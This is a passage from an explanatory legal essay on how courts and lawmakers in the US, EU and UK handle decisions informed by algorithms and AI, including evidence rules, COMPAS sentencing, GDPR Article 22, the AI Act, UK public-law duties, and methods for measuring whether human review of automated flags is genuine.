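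The committee's explanatory note tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether its training data represent the population concerned. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not proved the method reliable. An expert can overcome this by describing how developers trained the system and showing through validation studies that it rarely errs. The note therefore treats measured accuracy as a possible substitute for an explanation, much as the Supreme Court did with drug-detection dogs. But the party relying on the AI, unlike the dog's handler, starts with no presumption in its favour.

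The existing Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate an output (show that it is what the party says it is) with evidence that the process "produces an accurate result". Authentication is a lower standard than reliability, and according to the note, meeting it would not be enough under Rule 707. One suggestion is to abolish the provision. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a study of federal opinions from 2020 to April 2026, reports that a memorandum to the committee warned of unintended consequences for simpler machine evidence.

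The committee would divide the burden differently for deepfakes, realistic fabrications made with AI. Under its working draft, a party that calls a video fake must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If it does, the other side must prove that the video is more likely than not authentic. This resembles the English presumption, and Furman's report gives a similar justification, that it would be wasteful to make parties prove every recording genuine. The approach is easier to defend here than it was for Horizon, because someone who appears in a fake video knows where they were that day and may be able to show it, whereas Misra could not look inside the system that produced the evidence against her.

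Even if Rule 707 took effect, it would not apply to many of the decisions discussed so far. The Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply when a judge issues a warrant or sentences a defendant, so a detective could still base a warrant application on a face match, and a judge could still consider a risk score at sentencing. The rules do not govern benefits offices either.

The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to put the revised draft out for comment. It wanted specialists in AI and law to examine the draft first and help it decide whether any rule was necessary. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the earliest any version could then take effect was more than three years away.

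Specialists were to be heard in the autumn. PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026) says the committee will meet in Boston on 15 October. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, describes an October symposium on whether the drafts on AI evidence and deepfakes were needed. The project's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" it, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

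## Laws that require a person between the output and the decision

Rule 707 would not apply to sentencing judges or benefits offices. For decisions like theirs, lawmakers mostly require a person to take part, but the rules differ greatly in what that involves. The weakest kind requires only that a person be present, and Ruth Pettit's office would satisfy it by having an official press the button. A second kind gives the official power to overrule the flag. A third requires the official to make their own judgement about the £400 payments, and a fourth requires the official to have grounds of their own, such as a payslip.

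### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge cited the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison.

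In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not check a score used in his sentencing because its formula was secret, and that the score described a group of people rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and ruled that judges may consider such scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who has seen a score must also explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed".

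That requires the judge to have independent grounds, but the requirement is easy to meet at sentencing. A warrant application may fall short of probable cause without its face match, but sentencing has no such threshold. The law allows a range of sentences, and the defendant's record and the gravity of the offence will support almost any point within it. These factors would support a six-year sentence even if the score had added two of those years. The trial judge said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. Justice Marshall had refused to accept that kind of assurance from the agents in *Murray*.

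The court also ordered that every COMPAS score come with written warnings that the formula is secret, that some studies suggest the program rates minority offenders as higher risk disproportionately often, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. These warnings give judges good reasons to distrust a score but no guidance on how far to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

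### The European rule against solely automated decisions

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. Most later rules don't make this distinction between courts and other decision-makers. Under the French rule for courts, Loomis's judge could not have counted the score as even a partial ground.

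The European Union adopted the weaker version in Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, human intervention takes a decision outside this rule only if it is meaningful and not "just a token gesture". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, notes that the regulation's preamble refers to decisions "without any human intervention". The data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of that phrase, which would let an organisation avoid the rule by employing somebody just to click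 a button.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency gave her only an outline. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

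The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The Court was also concerned that applicants would otherwise lack protection, since the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA could have refused to explain it on the ground that it had not decided anything. When the score counts as the decision, the agency needs a legal basis for it and owes the applicant the kind of explanation the Court later described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

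The test in *SCHUFA* depends on how people behave, not on their formal powers. A bank clerk's freedom to approve a loan makes no difference if clerks hardly ever depart from the score. The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be. The judgment concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend it to cover a benefits office that acts on nearly every flag from an outside supplier. The same gap in protection would exist there, however.

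Courts have also examined claims that staff were involved. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the signals, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a related case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had used a fully automated process to suspend drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has stopped the practice and is appealing the fine.

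Article 22 may change because the European Commission has proposed replacing the article's prohibition with more permissive wording. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, opposed the proposal. The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, also appeared unwilling to go that far, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text left out the rewrite. The Council settled its position in October 2026 and, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, now enters talks with the other EU institutions. The existing text applies until they agree on a new law.

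### Passenger data

The most detailed European account of what a reviewer must do is in the Court of Justice's ruling of 21 June 2022 in C-817/19, a challenge by the Belgian human rights group Ligue des droits humains to a scheme for screening air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send their booking data to a police unit in each country. Software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria that supposedly indicate terrorism or serious crime.

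The directive already required someone to review each match "by non-automated means". The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software picked out proved to be false matches when an analyst reviewed them.

The Court upheld the directive, subject to a narrow reading of its terms. It set several conditions for the review:

- Each country must give its analysts clear rules, so that similar cases get similar treatment.
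- Analysts must check each match against objective criteria, both for whether this person may be involved in terrorism or serious crime and for whether the match is discriminatory.
- The unit must not pass on a match if the review produces nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion.
- The authorities must, where appropriate, prefer the analyst's result to the software's.
- The unit must keep records that allow others to check whether the processing was lawful.

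The analyst needs more than the power to overrule a match. They must use their own judgement and, in effect, have their own grounds, since a match they can't support goes no further. The Court also ruled out systems that change their own criteria through machine learning without human control. If nobody can say why a program produced a match, the analyst cannot properly review it and the passenger cannot properly contest it in court.

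Even so, the conditions leave much to the analyst's judgment. A passenger may match a criterion because they took an unusual route and bought the ticket in cash, and an analyst who looks at the same booking will find the same two facts. The review adds information if the analyst also consults other records and learns, for example, that the passenger was visiting a sick parent.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to automation bias by name. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also enable these people to stay aware that they may rely too much on the output. The high-risk list includes AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so it could cover an AI system behind a flag like Pettit's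 in the EU. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (text reproduced in Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024).

Understanding a system's limits doesn't always make people more careful. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which participants trusted an automated aid until they saw it make mistakes. They then distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. That explanation restored their trust even when that trust wasn't warranted. A training course that tells officials why the fraud system sometimes confuses rent with wages could therefore make them more comfortable with the system, unless the course also teaches them to check for rent.

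Article 14 gives overseers power and some help in forming a judgement, but does not require them to have any evidence besides the output. For biometric identification, it also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Brandon Mayfield's case shows that several experts comparing the same two images can make the same mistake, so a second check may not catch an error. National or EU law can also exempt the police and border authorities from the two-person requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate.

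Article 26(10) covers police searches of recorded images for a suspect's face or other biometric features. The police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on the output" of such a search. This rule would forbid an arrest like Alain Vizcay Osorio's if, as he alleges, the detective had only the match. It is less clear that the rule would have helped Porcha Woodruff, because the police also had the victim's identification, and the word "solely" does not require additional evidence to be independent of the match.

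Article 5, which lists banned uses of AI, contains a stricter rule. It prohibits systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The police must therefore have such facts before they can use the output.

The bans in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, including a rule that police may not act against someone solely on a live facial recognition match. The equivalent rule for recorded images does not apply yet. According to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement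 to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendment also relaxes a general duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, so organisations now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR, in force since 5 February 2026. The legislation, under the heading *Rights of the data subject*, classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The four articles work like this:

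1. Article 22A defines solely automated decisions and "significant" ones, which have a legal or similarly significant effect.
2. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.
3. Article 22C allows other significant decisions to be solely automated, but requires safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.
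4. Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The Data Protection Act uses the same test for the police, as *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) sets out. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the reform as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

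The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what would make human involvement meaningful. Reviewers need the authority to change the result and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. They must consider the relevant data in every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

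The guidance gives the example of a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automated clocking-in system. The ICO considers this review meaningful. The manager exercises judgement but has no other evidence of lateness. That is reasonable for a clock, which measures the relevant fact and whose records the employee can dispute. An official who reviewed Pettit's bank data in the same way would meet most of the criteria and still not know whether the money was wages.

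Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the safeguards in Article 22C do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced them. If an official's review of the flag counts as meaningful, Pettit's office no longer has a duty under Article 22C to tell her about the automated decision and let her contest it. She can still appeal under benefits law, and other data protection rules still apply. But an organisation gains more by calling its review meaningful when that review is weak, and the ICO (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently.

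The new Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its guidance on automated decisions was still forthcoming in mid-November (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that a statutory code is also in preparation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the present law "patchy and confused" and observes that people are often unaware that AI has affected them.

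### Older duties: to decide and to inquire

Long before AI, British public law had rules about officials who merely pass on someone else's answer. An authority with a discretionary power must not "fetter" it by committing itself in advance to one result. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that an official who follows an automated prompt without thinking may break this rule. They cite a 1970 case, *Lavender*, in which the housing minister refused permission to dig for gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. An office that issued a demand whenever its software recommended one would be handing over its decision in much the same way.

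The rule applies to only part of Pettit's case. The office may choose not to recover an overpayment, for instance if repayment would cause hardship, and it must not leave that choice to a machine. But whether the £2,400 was wages is a question of fact, on which the office has no discretion to fetter.

The duty of inquiry addresses the problem more directly. It is named after *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977). A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, instead of carrying out an approved plan to make all its schools comprehensive. It had little time to select pupils for the coming year, and teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to follow the plan.

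The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Lord Diplock considered whether he had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without them. An official is in a similar position if they know that Pettit's file has a flag, but not whether such flags distinguish wages from rent.

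Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the authority's duty to inquire should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much the authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output. Missing facts about error rates would then be a legal defect. The burden would also sensibly fall on the authority, which can commission one study for all its officials.

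Courts apply the duty leniently, though. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that how much to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. A department with a short, favourable test report from the software's supplier might well meet this standard. Paul Craig, a leading administrative law scholar, doubts that the standard is sufficient where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where it threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system becomes essential to a rational decision once an authority relies heavily on that system.

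Some rulings support a flexible duty of inquiry. The Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is for the authority to have the relevant information. In *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, Kumar-Banerjee (2026) reads a 2025 judgment as imposing a heavier duty of inquiry before the government detains migrants who show signs of severe mental illness.

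The nearest precedent, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), involves facial recognition but a different duty. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached its statutory duty to consider equality because it had never tried to establish whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer regarded the training data as a commercial secret. The force relied partly on having an officer check every match, but the court did not think this was enough, since people also make mistakes in identifying faces. The court had no evidence that the software was biased, but the failure to investigate was unlawful in itself, which is close to the result Huq wants from *Tameside*.

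Claimants would find it harder to win by showing that an official suffered from automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson distinguish two kinds of case. If an official ignored the letter from Pettit's brother in her file, she can argue that the official overlooked a relevant consideration, and the court need not ask why. If she complains that officials have come to accept almost every flag, she needs data about many decisions, which the government may not have collected, or may not have published in enough detail. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the duty of inquiry and equality law can oblige public bodies to collect such data about their own processes.

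### Whether oversight protects people or the tool

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, thinks lawmakers are wrong to rely on human oversight as a remedy for flawed algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because experiments show that they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies legitimise tools that governments should not be using. A legislature worried about a flawed algorithm adds a human reviewer and approves the algorithm, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer.

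In *Loomis*, the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but allowed its use. It assumed that judges who knew of the doubts would correct for them, although no one had shown that they could.

Green does not conclude that machines should decide alone. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm. Usually, the agency adopts the tool first and assumes that the reviewer will catch its errors.

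Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person without much thought, but point out that correcting errors is only one reason to do so. A person may also give the affected party a hearing, supply a justification, take responsibility, or slow the process down. A reviewer who rarely catches mistakes could still be worth having for one of these purposes. They advise lawmakers to specify the purpose and design the job around it. A courteous hearing would do little for Pettit, however, if the official then issued a wrong demand.

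The experimental evidence is also more mixed than Green's first objection implies. Hotline workers in Allegheny County recognised many scores that were too low, helped by information the tool had not used. His objection is strongest against rules that have a person review an output with no other information.

The passenger-data case supports both sides of the argument about legitimacy. The promise of individual review helped the scheme survive even though five in six of its matches were false, much as Green would predict. But that figure was available to use against the scheme only because analysts had checked the matches and recorded what they found.

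### Measuring whether a review is real

Green's demand for evidence raises the practical question of what an office should measure. The obvious candidate is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject. It depends on three things that the office usually doesn't know:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that reviewers reject) + (share that are right × share of those that reviewers reject)

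Four invented offices, each with 1,000 flags to review, show how little the rate reveals by itself.

| Office | Wrong flags rejected | Correct flags rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, fairly good system | 40 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 4% |
| Reviewers who reject flags at random, same system | 2 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 4% |
| Careful reviewers, very good system | 5 of 5 | 0 of 995 | 0.5% |
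| Reviewers who accept nearly everything, fairly good system | 0 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 0.5% |

If reviewers reject only 0.5% of a system's flags, they may be reviewing an excellent system well or barely reviewing it at all. Setting a higher target doesn't solve this, because reviewers can meet a target of 4% by rejecting flags at random. Changes in the rate are more informative. If a software update doubles the number of wrong flags and reviewers reject no more than before, they are probably not noticing the additional errors.

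Time per case is mainly useful for identifying reviews that cannot have happened. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months using an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures. A long time per case is much weaker evidence that a review did happen, because an official may leave a file open without reading it. A log of which documents the official opened is better evidence, since it would show whether anyone had opened the letter from Pettit's brother.

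Planted errors can be used to measure whether reviewers reject wrong outputs, which is what matters most. Airports already do something similar by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. A benefits office could mix 100 fictitious, wrongly flagged files with real ones. If officials rejected 80 of those flags, the office could estimate that they catch about 80% of such errors, give or take roughly 8 percentage points. It would also need to investigate a random sample of real flags thoroughly to learn how often the system is wrong. If 5% of flags are wrong and officials miss a fifth of those, about 10 of every 1,000 flags will lead to a wrong demand.

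The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Officials may catch every wrong date of birth but miss every error involving a flatmate's rent, so the office should report the results for each type of error separately. It should also include files that the system wrongly failed to flag, to reveal omission errors.

The number of planted errors matters too, because people overlook things they seldom see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the same holds for files, reviewers will become worse at catching errors as the system improves and errors become rarer, and an office that plants many errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch them in ordinary work. Planting fewer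 errors makes the test more realistic, but collecting enough results then takes longer.

A reviewer could pass all these tests and still issue demands on weak grounds, because rejecting obvious mistakes is easier than proving the remaining cases. To check the grounds, the office can take a sample of finished files, remove the flag and everything that merely repeats it, and give the files to a second official who doesn't know the outcome. If that official cannot justify the demand from what is left, the reviewer was relying on the flag.
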